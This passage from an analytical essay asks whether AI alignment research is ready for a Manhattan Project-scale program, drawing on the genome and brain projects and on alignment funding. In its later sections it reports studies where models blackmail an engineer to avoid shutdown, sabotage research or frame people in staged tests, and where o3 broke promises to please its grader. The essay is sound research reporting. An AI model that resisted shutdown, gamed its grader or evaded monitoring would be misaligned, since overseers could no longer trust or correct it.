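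Markram replied that the criticism was "premature" and compared it to the backlash against the genome project (BBC News' *Neuroscientists attack 'off-course' human brain project*). Eminent biologists had indeed opposed the genome project and turned out to be wrong, so protests by insiders are weak evidence that a field isn't ready. The content of their objections matters more. The genome project's critics mostly complained about cost, drudgery and lost grants, and the 1988 plan dealt with all three before the main spending began. The brain project's critics objected to its scientific goal, and the Commission heard them only after it had chosen the project and its leaders.

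A 27-person mediation committee then reviewed the project. According to *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation written for the Commission, the committee recommended that the project set concrete objectives it could reach in the time available, concentrate on fewer activities and bring back research on cognition. In February 2015 the board voted to replace the three-person executive committee with a larger one. The project gradually put more of its effort into shared data, software and computing.

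The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023, after spending €607 million, €406 million of it from the EU. It had produced an atlas with detailed maps of about 200 brain regions, and EBRAINS, an online platform where researchers can find data and run simulations, but it had not simulated a human brain. One group was testing whether a computer model of a patient's brain could help surgeons find the source of epileptic seizures, in a trial with 356 participants. The project's scientists also published more than 3,000 papers.

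Pipa and colleagues think the project transformed brain research. Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist who took part in it, told Scientific American, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." These judgments can both be right, because the atlas and the platform are clearly useful but are not what Markram promised. The evaluation also doesn't compare them with what neuroscientists might have achieved with €607 million in ordinary grants.

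Funding a program in phases creates a checkpoint only if it includes a test that the program can fail. The 1996 genome pilots had such a test. The European Commission funded the Human Brain Project in four phases, but the project's biggest change of direction came from a protest letter. Sponsors can also encourage overpromising. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist outside the project, doubted that it would have won the money without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal".

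The US BRAIN Initiative, also announced in 2013, began with tools for cataloging brain cells, recording their activity and tracing their connections. Its director, John Ngai, defended this approach to Scientific American, saying that big science need not mean moonshots, "especially when the steps toward major goals are uncertain". In 2024, an international group partly funded by the initiative published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. With such a map, researchers can test a simulation on a brain much smaller than a human's.

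The comparison favors starting with tools, but it isn't decisive. The BRAIN Initiative has spent several times as much as the Human Brain Project, and it hasn't explained how the brain works either. A program that promises only tools can hardly fail, but that makes it harder for a sponsor to tell whether the money is bringing a larger goal closer.

### What a failed launch can damage

In the decision example, a failed program only wastes money. If failure also does harm worth 5, launching now is worth 2 − 0.7 × 5 = −1.5, and the sponsor should no longer launch without knowing whether the field is ready, however close the deadline.

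Some of that harm comes from committing to the wrong method. A large program buys equipment, trains staff and signs contracts to suit one approach, which gives many people a reason to defend it. If the United States had built sequencing factories in 1988, it would have filled them with machines that were obsolete within ten years. Strategic Computing's managers had a similar problem when they discounted neural networks.

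A big program can also crowd out rival approaches. The 1988 committee asked for new money to prevent this, but a sponsor can't always provide new scientists too, and groups that don't share the program's approach may be left without support. Eighteen laboratories left the Human Brain Project, the largest program in European neuroscience, after its leaders decided that their work was not central. If those laboratories had the right approach, the program would have delayed the discovery it was meant to produce.

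Lost trust is the longest-lasting harm, and the genome project's history includes an example. In the early 1980s, Cook-Deegan writes, the NIH turned down several attempts to persuade it to build a genetic map of the human chromosomes. The obvious way to pay for one was a contract, and biologists distrusted contracts partly because the NIH had used them for cancer research "of only marginal usefulness". The cancer program did a lot of good in other ways, but the distrust it left hindered a much readier project years later. A private company and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a medical charity, paid for much of the mapping instead. By 1987, their two laboratories had produced more than half of the DNA markers on the human map.

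Pipa and colleagues, who otherwise praise the Human Brain Project warmly, say its early quarrels still cause "a partial polarization in the field".

Sponsors need not always hold back when readiness is uncertain. Each of these harms grows with the size of the launch, so sponsors have reason to look for smaller ways to learn what they would learn from a full launch.

### Smaller ways to find out

DARPA, the agency behind Strategic Computing, usually works on a much smaller scale. A program manager, hired for only a few years, picks a technical problem and pays several teams to try different approaches to it. The manager sets milestones and can stop funding a team that misses them. Other agencies have copied this model, including ARPA-E, the US government's agency for advanced energy research.

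A sponsor can sometimes test readiness cheaply, as DARPA did with a race for driverless vehicles. In March 2004 the agency offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle crossed 142 miles of desert fastest within a time limit. The best vehicle went just over seven miles. DARPA repeated the contest in October 2005 with a $2 million prize, and five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. The teams paid most of their own costs, so for a few million dollars the agency learned that the problem, which Strategic Computing had failed to solve, was now largely solved. Because the race tested only desert driving, it did not show when cars would be able to drive themselves through a city, which took about 15 more years.

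The broader evidence on such agencies is mixed. DARPA's admirers point to the forerunner of the internet and to its 2013 award of up to $25 million to Moderna for work on mRNA, but these are remembered successes from a long list of programs. ARPA-E is easier to judge because researchers have compared its projects with others. A National Academies review in 2017 found that about half of its projects had led to published papers, a quarter had attracted further funding and 13% had produced patents. Anna Goldstein and colleagues reported in 2020 that start-ups with ARPA-E money patented about twice as fast as similar clean-energy companies, but were not clearly more successful as businesses. These findings suggest that the model produces inventions, but they are weaker evidence on whether the agency can tell when a whole field is ready.

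A focused research organization is a newer option, which the scientists Adam Marblestone and Samuel Rodriques began promoting around 2020. It is a nonprofit team with full-time staff, a budget of tens of millions of dollars and a fixed life of about five years. It builds one tool or dataset that is too large for a university laboratory and not profitable enough for a company. Convergent Research, a nonprofit that sets up these organizations, launched the first ones in 2021. One of its teams develops Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs, and another works on cheaper ways to map the connections between brain cells.

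There is still little evidence on focused research organizations. Lean has become very popular among mathematicians, but it was already successful before one of them took it over. Nobody seems to have compared these teams with similar groups funded in other ways. They are still attractive as tests of readiness because each must write down its milestones before it starts. If a skilled team with enough money and a detailed plan cannot reach them, a program a thousand times larger would probably have met the same obstacle. Twenty such teams at $50 million each would cost $1 billion, less than 1% of what a Manhattan-sized program would cost today in its peak year alone.

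Small tests can also be misleading when an effect appears only at a large scale. Fermi's pile would not have worked with a tenth of its uranium and graphite, and the worst energy losses in tokamaks appeared only when researchers heated the plasma strongly. When a small test fails, a sponsor has to ask whether theory predicts that a larger one would succeed. Theory did predict this for Fermi's pile, because physicists could calculate how many neutrons would escape from a pile of any given size.

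### Which work to do early

A sponsor with years to spare also has to decide what to do first. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), considers this question for work on risks that could destroy humanity's future, with AI as the main example. Ord's argument for waiting is that people can't see far ahead clearly, so someone who works on a distant threat may choose the wrong threat or approach, or solve a problem that others would have solved anyway with better tools. Ord therefore thinks it quite plausible that specific research done now could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

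Other work is worth more when people do it early. One kind is what Ord calls course setting, or finding out whether an effort is going in the right direction. Others are improving an organization's skills and efficiency, and increasing the people and money available later. This growth compounds, so an effort that grows by 20% a year is 95 times as large after 25 years, but only 2.5 times as large after five.

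Pilots and gates are mostly course setting in this sense, so they should come early. Ord makes an exception for specific research that serves the same purposes, for example by showing whether a risk is real or by making a subject respectable enough to attract other scientists. The genome pilots served these purposes by showing which methods worked and by training the groups that later did most of the sequencing.

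Ord also allows for research with a long serial part, which must start early even if its planners can't see the end clearly. Ord was least sure about this point, because the examples from business suggested a lead time of only a couple of years. In science it can be much longer. Fifteen years passed between Karikó and Weissman's modified mRNA and the first COVID-19 vaccines, and 25 between the discovery of *src*'s origin and the approval of imatinib. Extra money might have shortened both waits, but probably not to two years.

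The argument depends heavily on how much time is left. In 2014 Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among leading researchers. That left 25 to 35 years, enough for a movement to grow and for early mistakes to matter a great deal. With only five years left, growth has little time to help, and people can see more clearly what they need to do because the threat is closer. Both changes favor direct work on the problem. But research that needs fifteen years of successive steps would not finish in time unless somebody found a way to make each step faster.

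## What large alignment projects have been proposed, and what does each take for granted?

A "Manhattan Project for AI safety" can mean either of two projects. In one, a government or company builds the most advanced AI itself, under conditions meant to keep it safe. In the other, a sponsor funds alignment research while others build the AI. The first project can make its systems more capable with methods that already work, but it has to assume that alignment research will keep pace. The second depends on alignment research advancing far enough before other developers' systems become too capable to control with the available methods.

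### Building advanced AI under government control

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), the economist Samuel Hammond proposed making the leading AI companies join a venture under the Department of Energy or another civilian agency. They could continue their ordinary commercial work freely, but for models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, they would have to disclose their plans in confidence and accept outside audits. The largest training runs could take place only in secure government data centers with no internet connection.

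Hammond wanted the government to build models far more powerful than companies could then afford, including some it had reason to think were dangerous, so that researchers could study them years before they reached the market. He thought several billion dollars would be enough, since training GPT-4 had cost at most about $200 million. Several billion dollars would no longer put the government ahead of companies, because they now spend far more than that.

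The proposal assumes that researchers mainly lack powerful models to study and enough people to study them. Hammond described interpretability, or working out what happens inside a model, as labor-intensive work that the data centers could support as a kind of jobs program. If so, many people could work on it at once. But in his own example, OpenAI had just used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much older model, and only about 1,000 of the explanations accounted for at least 80% of what the neuron did. Hammond notes that the most interesting neurons tend to do several things at once. The neuron may therefore be the wrong thing to explain, in which case adding more people to explain neurons would not solve the problem.

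Hammond did not assume that the project would succeed. He argued that if alignment turned out to be as hard as the pessimists feared, the project would at least produce solid evidence for shutting AI development down. The project would therefore be partly a pilot, though an unusually dangerous one. Hammond accepted that a training run might jump straight to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and preferred that any such jump happen in a sealed facility.

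In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at every kind of intellectual work. The program's main purpose was to acquire AGI before China did. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how to make such a project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the government should start one.

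Hastings-Woodhouse assumes less about readiness than Hammond does. The project's first priority would be to find out how hard alignment is, and to keep checking. Continued success at preventing deception as models grew would suggest that alignment was fairly easy, and repeated failure would suggest that it was hard. Each line of alignment research would have its own team, because nobody knows which will work. A board of technical experts would have legal power to refuse new training runs, and staff would have to make a positive case for safety at each checkpoint.

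The genome project used similar gates, and they are only useful if the leaders are willing to stop the project. A government that had started it to beat China would find stopping very hard, especially if the evidence against continuing was ambiguous.

### Paying for research alone

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, made an influential case for the second kind of project in 2023. He cited an estimate of about 300 alignment researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning. OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman systems had about seven members in a company of 400. The usual training method relied on people to judge a model's answers, and he expected it to fail once models did work that people could not judge. He wanted billion-dollar efforts as ambitious as Operation Warp Speed or the Moon landing.

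Aschenbrenner gave two reasons for thinking the alignment problem could be solved. First, so few people had worked on it that their lack of success was almost no evidence that it was unsolvable. Second, alignment had become an experimental science, because researchers could now test ideas on real models. For example, his colleague Collin Burns had helped develop a way to look for signs of honesty inside a model without relying on human judgments of its answers.

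The first reason is fair, but it only removes an argument for pessimism. The case for the program therefore depends on the second, which shows that researchers can run experiments but not that they know which ones would solve the problem. Aschenbrenner himself thought the closest thing to a plausible plan, using weaker AI systems to help supervise stronger ones, amounted to improvising and hoping. He was asking for the program before anyone had a plan, as the Senate's cancer panel did in 1970.

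Some of his readers replied that alignment is impossible in principle, because people's values conflict and no system can satisfy everyone. This objection is aimed at a much more ambitious goal than his, which was to get AI systems to reliably do what their operators ask.

Byrd (2024), in *A+AI*, asked the American government for "a crash project of research" on threats ranging from disinformation and job losses to superintelligence. Byrd conceded that "we can't even define what alignment would mean", which is a clear conceptual bottleneck. In a chart of remedies, Byrd accordingly gave research only a "maybe" against AI that destroys civilization. Byrd took the uncertainty as a reason to start soon, which may well be right for small projects, but it is a poor reason to start with a very large one.

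The New Lines Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, assumes much more. It wants the government to coordinate $1.5 billion of spending over five years on neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic. The institute argues that the most versatile forms of machine learning are not becoming reliable enough for the most sensitive uses. That may be right, but the plan also depends on neuro-symbolic AI doing better, and it would commit most of the money before anyone has shown that the method works for the most capable systems.

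### OpenAI's Superalignment team

The closest thing to a crash program on alignment was OpenAI's Superalignment team, set up in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who already led its alignment research. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a huge scale.

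The program had a goal, a deadline and a budget. It assumed that alignment was mainly a machine learning problem, which good engineers from outside the field could help solve, and that the missing ideas would come from experiments or from the automated researcher itself.

In December 2023 the team published an experiment in which a small model stood in for human supervisors. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, many of which were wrong. When they adjusted the training to give weight to GPT-4's own confident answers, it performed on language tasks at about the level of GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor but below what it could do if trained on correct answers. The result was encouraging, though a weak model may make different mistakes from a human supervisor.

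The program lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other groups, saying it wanted to integrate safety work more closely with the rest of its research. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune magazine, citing unnamed former staff, reported that the team never received anything close to a fifth and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

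Personal conflict played a part too. ITPro's *OpenAI's former chief scientist just raised $1bn for a new firm* recalls that Sutskever initially backed the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. But the complaints about computing power point to a problem that would have existed anyway. OpenAI could use the same chips to train and sell its products, and nobody outside the company could enforce its promise. The promise was also fixed at a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power doubled every year, that amount would be little more than 1% of the total by 2027.

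Superalignment ended too early, and received too little of its promised budget, to show whether alignment was ready for a crash program. The American fusion plan of 1980 failed to show whether fusion was ready for the same reasons.

Sutskever in effect moved from a research project to a building project when he later co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that intends to build superintelligence and make it safe at the same time. It had raised $1 billion when it had ten employees.

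Later proposals try to secure resources for safety research more firmly. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes two from this year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants AI companies to reserve minimum shares of their computing power for customers and for safety research that outsiders can see. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants safety researchers to use the extra time that slower development would give them.

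Gan models where the extra computing power should come from. In the model, if full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving computing power early from customers to safety research cuts the chance to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Gan assumes that computing power spent on safety research produces knowledge that makes later systems less dangerous. If the field lacks a basic idea, the same computing power might achieve very little.

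### What sponsors are paying for now

The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, charities and companies. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in subjects from learning theory to economics. One group will design rules and incentives for AI systems, and another will try to make the outcome of training easier to predict.

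This is a portfolio of fairly independent projects with no shared roadmap, so it doesn't need the field to be ready for a crash program. The 60 projects share at most £27 million, so the average grant is no more than £450,000. The number of applications shows that plenty of scientists want to work on alignment. It's weaker evidence that good projects are going unfunded, because the institute rejected seven of every eight applications before asking for a full proposal, based on their quality and relevance as well as its budget.

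The largest charitable funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and should exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It committed $352 million in August alone. It recently gave more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control untrustworthy models. Twelve days after first discussing the idea, it approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute.

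Coefficient Giving's biggest AI safety grant, up to $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization under Geoffrey Irving that works on mathematical theory and rigorous experiments. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains the timing by saying that the best AI systems can now make real progress on theory. The group hopes either to make alignment more certain or to find out why it is hard, so it does not take success for granted. Of the total, $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the group needs, which measure its capacity to use the money rather than its research progress.

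Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, launched in September 2026, looks for people to start new AI safety organizations and offers a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder. It calls top talent "the bottleneck to progress", and its front page mentions "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". The project assumes that the field has many known problems and too few teams. This could be true of practical jobs such as auditing and incident investigation, where other industries offer a model to copy, but false of alignment itself.

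The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), in Cambridge, Massachusetts, starts from nearly the opposite belief, that AI safety needs new definitions before it can have reliable methods. Its founders are the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan and the AI researcher Adam Kalai, who left OpenAI to start it. Their model is cryptography. Cryptographers used to invent a code, wait for somebody to break it and patch the hole. The field changed when researchers defined exactly what a secure code must withstand, and then designed codes that provably met the definition, given certain mathematical assumptions.

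RESI thinks the bottleneck is conceptual, so it proposes bringing together a small number of exceptional people, with AI tools to help them. Its argument doesn't rely on a huge budget. The plan assumes that the ideas will arrive in time. The institute says the approach "has to be" fast enough, which states a need but doesn't show that the approach will meet it. More usefully, it points out that partial results could improve current systems along the way.

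### How the sums compare with the Manhattan Project

Nobody is spending anything like $130 billion a year on alignment, the sum that would match the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP.

| Program or proposal | Amount | Compared with $130 billion |
|---|---|---|
| UK Alignment Project | £27 million in total | about 0.03% |
| Resolution | up to $160 million in total | 0.1% |
| New Lines Institute's proposal | $300 million a year | 0.2% |
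| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | over $1 billion committed in 2026 | 0.8% |
| Program in RAND's study | $10 billion | 8% |
| Jones's lower estimate | 1% of GDP a year, or $325 billion | 250% |

Several of these amounts cover more than one year, so the comparison overstates their relative size. The table also leaves out AI companies' own alignment research.

The American government spends billions of dollars on AI in general. Stan's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026) reports that federal agencies have committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up research in 278 projects. CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* puts total federal spending on non-defense AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in 2025. By contrast, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main office for understanding advanced AI, has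 an operating budget of $15 million. IFP, a think tank, estimates that the center needs at least $84 million a year for the tasks the government has already given it.

The last two rows of the table come from economic arguments for spending more. In March 2026 RAND examined whether a $10 billion national program of research on trustworthy AI could be justified. It used break-even analysis, which calculates how much good a program would have to do to repay its cost. If an AI disaster would cost one year of American output, or $32.5 trillion, the program would break even if it lowered the probability of disaster by about 0.03 percentage points.

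Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, concludes that the United States should spend far more, at least 1% of GDP a year, on reducing the risk, according to *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (2025), a summary of his paper. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) Jones told Stanford GSB (2026), the university's business school, that even a 1% chance of catastrophe would justify action on a large economic scale.

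A rough calculation shows why. If avoiding one death is worth $10 million, close to the value American agencies use, then removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, slightly more than annual US GDP per person. Spread over ten years, that would justify spending about 10% of GDP a year to remove the risk completely. Research that removed only a tenth of the risk would justify about 1% a year, and research that removed none of it would justify no spending.

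These arguments concern the worth of success, not readiness, because none of them establishes how much risk the research would remove.

### Whether the field could absorb billions

Estimates of the field's size depend on who is counted. The 300 people Aschenbrenner cited were full-time technical researchers. A 2025 count by Stephen McAleese found about 600, along with 500 people in policy and other non-technical work. An essay on the blog The Counterfactual puts the number working on AI risk of all kinds at "a few thousand people", and concludes that the capacity to absorb billions of dollars for research "doesn't exist". It proposes spending the first billions on films, advertising and lobbying, because those industries can already use large sums.

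The arithmetic supports the essay on an immediate launch. A budget of $130 billion a year would come to $43 million for each of 3,000 people. Paying each of them $1 million, the top of the essay's range for most senior researchers at AI companies, would use only $3 billion. Nearly all the rest would have to go to computing power, which a sponsor can buy much faster than it can train scientists. But researchers would still have to know which experiments are worth running.

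Even handing out the money is slow. According to the same essay, 30 to 60 people in the whole field choose what to fund as their job, and three of them moved $140 million in a year for Coefficient Giving's technical team. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that dozens of donors hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance in the next several years, but have very few advisers on where to give. That piece is partly an appeal for job applicants, so its author has a reason to stress the shortage. But Coefficient Giving also names staff time as the main limit on its work, and it has little to gain from admitting this to people seeking its grants.

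The claim that the field can't absorb billions is more plausible for next year than for the next ten years. The Counterfactual itself recommends ways to raise the limit, such as matching company salaries and training more grantmakers. Coefficient Giving's commitments have grown about sixfold in two years, far faster than the NIH budget grew during its doubling. But these commitments are promises, some covering several years, and it is too early to know how much useful research the money will buy. The counts of 300 and 600 very roughly suggest that the technical field has been doubling every two years. At that rate, it would take about eight years to reach 10,000 people.

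### The quarrel over nuclear analogies

In the fall of 2026, several writers attacked the atomic bomb comparison itself. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and the economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) rejected the comparison in a Financial Times column.

There are good reasons to doubt the comparison between alignment research and the Manhattan Project. The bomb had one customer, the government, whereas companies develop AI for a mass market and can copy a finished model in minutes. The bomb's builders could prove their success with one explosion, but an aligned system has to keep behaving well in situations that nobody has tested. Secrecy, which suited a weapon, would defeat much of the purpose of alignment research, because a safety method protects people only if rival developers use it.

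*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would alarm China and invite sabotage, or start the race it was supposed to win. This objection is serious for a government that wants to build advanced AI itself, but it hardly applies to one that pays for alignment research and publishes the results, because China would have no reason to fear them and could use them too.

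Hammond admits that the Manhattan Project is an imperfect analogy. He chose it to contrast his proposal with calls to pause AI research, since the wartime project tried to master atomic weapons rather than slow their arrival. He also points out that the idea of international nuclear inspection grew out of a 1946 report with roots in the project, so a national AI project might be a first step toward an international one. Critics can answer that the inspectors came years later, after an arms race had begun.

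Other advocates prefer a more peaceful precedent than the bomb project. Aschenbrenner's examples were Operation Warp Speed and the Moon landing. Apollo is an appealing model because it was a civilian program with a public goal and produced no weapon. But it is a worse guide to readiness because, unlike the bomb project, it had all seven signs when it began. Anyone who wants to copy Apollo is therefore assuming, probably unintentionally, that alignment is in an even better state than nuclear physics was in 1941.

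In *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, Coral calls the nuclear analogy counterproductive and recommends the Human Genome Project as a guide to directing a powerful technology toward public benefit. The genome project's openness is one of the features most useful to an alignment project. In 1996 the main sequencing centers agreed to release new data within 24 hours, long before publishing papers about it. An alignment project could share most of its methods just as early, but it would have to withhold some results, such as a detailed account of how a model had escaped its monitors.

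## Does alignment research show the signs of readiness?

At the end of 2026, alignment research shows several of the seven signs of readiness for AI systems already in use, but hardly any for systems far more capable than people. Much of the best evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which can run experiments that outsiders cannot, but which also have products to sell.

### Would experts recognize success?

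In *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment*, the philosophers Friederich and Dung (2026) argue that people who talk of "solving" alignment often assume something as clear-cut as whether an atomic bomb explodes. They name five assumptions, any of which may be false: alignment is binary, so a system either has it or lacks it; it is a natural kind, a category that exists independently of human purposes, as gold does; it is mainly a technical and scientific problem; people can realistically achieve it; and researchers can clearly operationalize it, or turn it into something they can measure.

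Opponents of AI companies also talk about alignment as a problem that can be solved. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) quotes a call for all AI development to stop until the alignment problem has a solution. The paper argues that alignment is instead a form of risk control. On that view, alignment is more like fire safety, which a city can improve but never finish.

The best reply is that a crash program can do without most of these assumptions. Vaccines protect by degrees, and in June 2020 American regulators announced that a COVID-19 vaccine would have to be at least 50% effective. Landing on the Moon isn't a natural kind either. A sponsor only needs a criterion for success that experts accept beforehand, and that criterion can be a convention. The other six signs are supposed to help decide whether the goal is realistically achievable.

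But alignment failures may not form a natural kind. The campaigners of 1970 wanted a cure for cancer, which turned out to be many diseases with different causes. If flattery, deception and seizing resources likewise have different causes in AI systems, no single method will prevent them all, and organizing a program around one "solution" would be a mistake.

Alignment also looks more technical if one separates the problem of getting a system to do what its operator intends from the problem of deciding whose intentions should count. Researchers can work on the first problem and leave the second to politics. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) objects that some failures fit neither problem because they come from how organizations share information and power. For example, a company might withhold the data others need to check its model.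 More research would not fix that, but a research program could still reach its own goal, much as physicists could build a bomb without knowing how governments would control it.

The most important assumption is that researchers can measure success. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes the field for having no clear guidelines for deciding what behavior is acceptable. In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, Dung argues that researchers' values strongly influence even the field's experimental work, so two teams could measure different things and both report success. In practice, researchers get around this by measuring particular failures, such as how often a model resorts to blackmail in a staged dilemma. This doesn't require a definition of alignment, and a crash program could set targets for a hundred such failures.

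This works as long as people can recognize a failure. If a system's plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, experts have no agreed observation that would count as success. Friederich and Dung's objection is therefore fairly weak for present systems and strong for superhuman ones. They also worry that the Manhattan Project framing encourages companies to develop AI faster than is responsible, presumably because a solution seems to be on its way. That is a good reason for sponsors to be careful about what they promise, but it is separate from whether the field is ready.

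### Does alignment have a working core?

The best candidate for a working core is training that makes a model behave well in situations the training did not cover. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to prevent this by giving Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, different kinds of extra training. They measured how often it misbehaved in three staged situations, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

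The obvious remedy, showing the model about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing very similar temptations, hardly helped. Examples worked much better when the AI also reasoned about its values, or when it faced no temptation itself and only gave thoughtful advice to a user with an ethical problem. The table gives amounts in tokens, the word fragments that models process.

| Extra training | Tokens | Harmful choices |
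|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Refusing similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusing, with reasoning about values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite | about 3 million | 19% |

In the final rewrite, a Claude model revised each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. This reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not written to target blackmail. The benefit of such documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and an automated grader rewards the good ones.

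Kutasov and colleagues have some evidence that the broader training teaches more than how to pass a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained directly on staged dilemmas, almost never chose blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training. So researchers can produce the effect repeatedly and know several ways to strengthen it. They don't fully understand why it works, which was also true of early vaccines.

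Other results in the same study are less encouraging. Training directly on staged dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, so a developer who relied on it could hide the problem without fixing it. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and the gap persisted even in Opus 4.5. The researchers take this as a sign that a model does not fully adopt the character it is trained to have. They also cannot rule out harmful behavior in situations their tests don't cover, so a very large program could not yet rely on this work as its core.

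A theory could serve as the core instead, as it partly did for the atomic bomb. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) provides a way to measure a model's motives, which such a theory would need. A reward-seeking model tries to satisfy whatever grades it rather than do what its developers want. Both aims lead to the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so ordinary tests can't tell them apart.

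The researchers separated the two aims by training two copies of a model on invented documents that changed what each copy believed. According to one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could finish by breaking an explicit promise. They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, saved during a training run that included no safety training.

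| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would earn a reward. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow as companies use more reinforcement learning, because pleasing the grader helps in nearly every training task. The versions tested were not finished products, and the strength of the trend varied across tests. The method measures a motive a model already has and can't predict which motives a future model will acquire.

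More varied training could also encourage reward-seeking. Suppose training consists of a million attempts, split evenly among different kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn a reward in 100,000 attempts if there are ten kinds, but in only 1,000 if there are a thousand. A strategy that works on every kind, as reward-seeking might, can earn a reward in all million attempts in both cases.

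This argument seems to conflict with Kutasov's results, in which variety improved behavior. The likely explanation is that variety strengthens whatever strategy gets the most reward across all the tasks. That strategy is good behavior if the rewards always match what the developers want, but it is pleasing the grader if they often don't. Kutasov and colleagues likewise don't think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

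This kind of reasoning is far from a theory. In 1941, physicists could put limits on a bomb's critical mass that were tight enough for the decision they faced, but there is no comparable calculation of how often a much more capable model will betray its users.

### Would solving the listed problems be enough?

Alignment researchers have plenty of lists of open problems and priorities. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey by Anwar and colleagues, describes 18 challenges and poses more than 200 research questions. In 2025 a large international group of researchers agreed on the *Singapore Consensus*, which sorts priorities into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems in use. Both can help someone choose a project, but neither is a roadmap, because neither puts the work in order or argues that finishing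 it would solve the alignment problem. Many of the items are still basic questions about how language models work, much as a list for nuclear physics in 1932 might have included the question of what holds the nucleus together.

For present systems, the closest thing to a sufficient list is the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The company defends several claims that, if true, would together make catastrophic harm from its current models unlikely. It claims, for example, that the models probably lack strong abilities to act in secret, that the misbehavior it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it has failed to notice is very unlikely. It also claims that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit some of the damage if it were wrong. A company could turn each claim into a set of research tasks.

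METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

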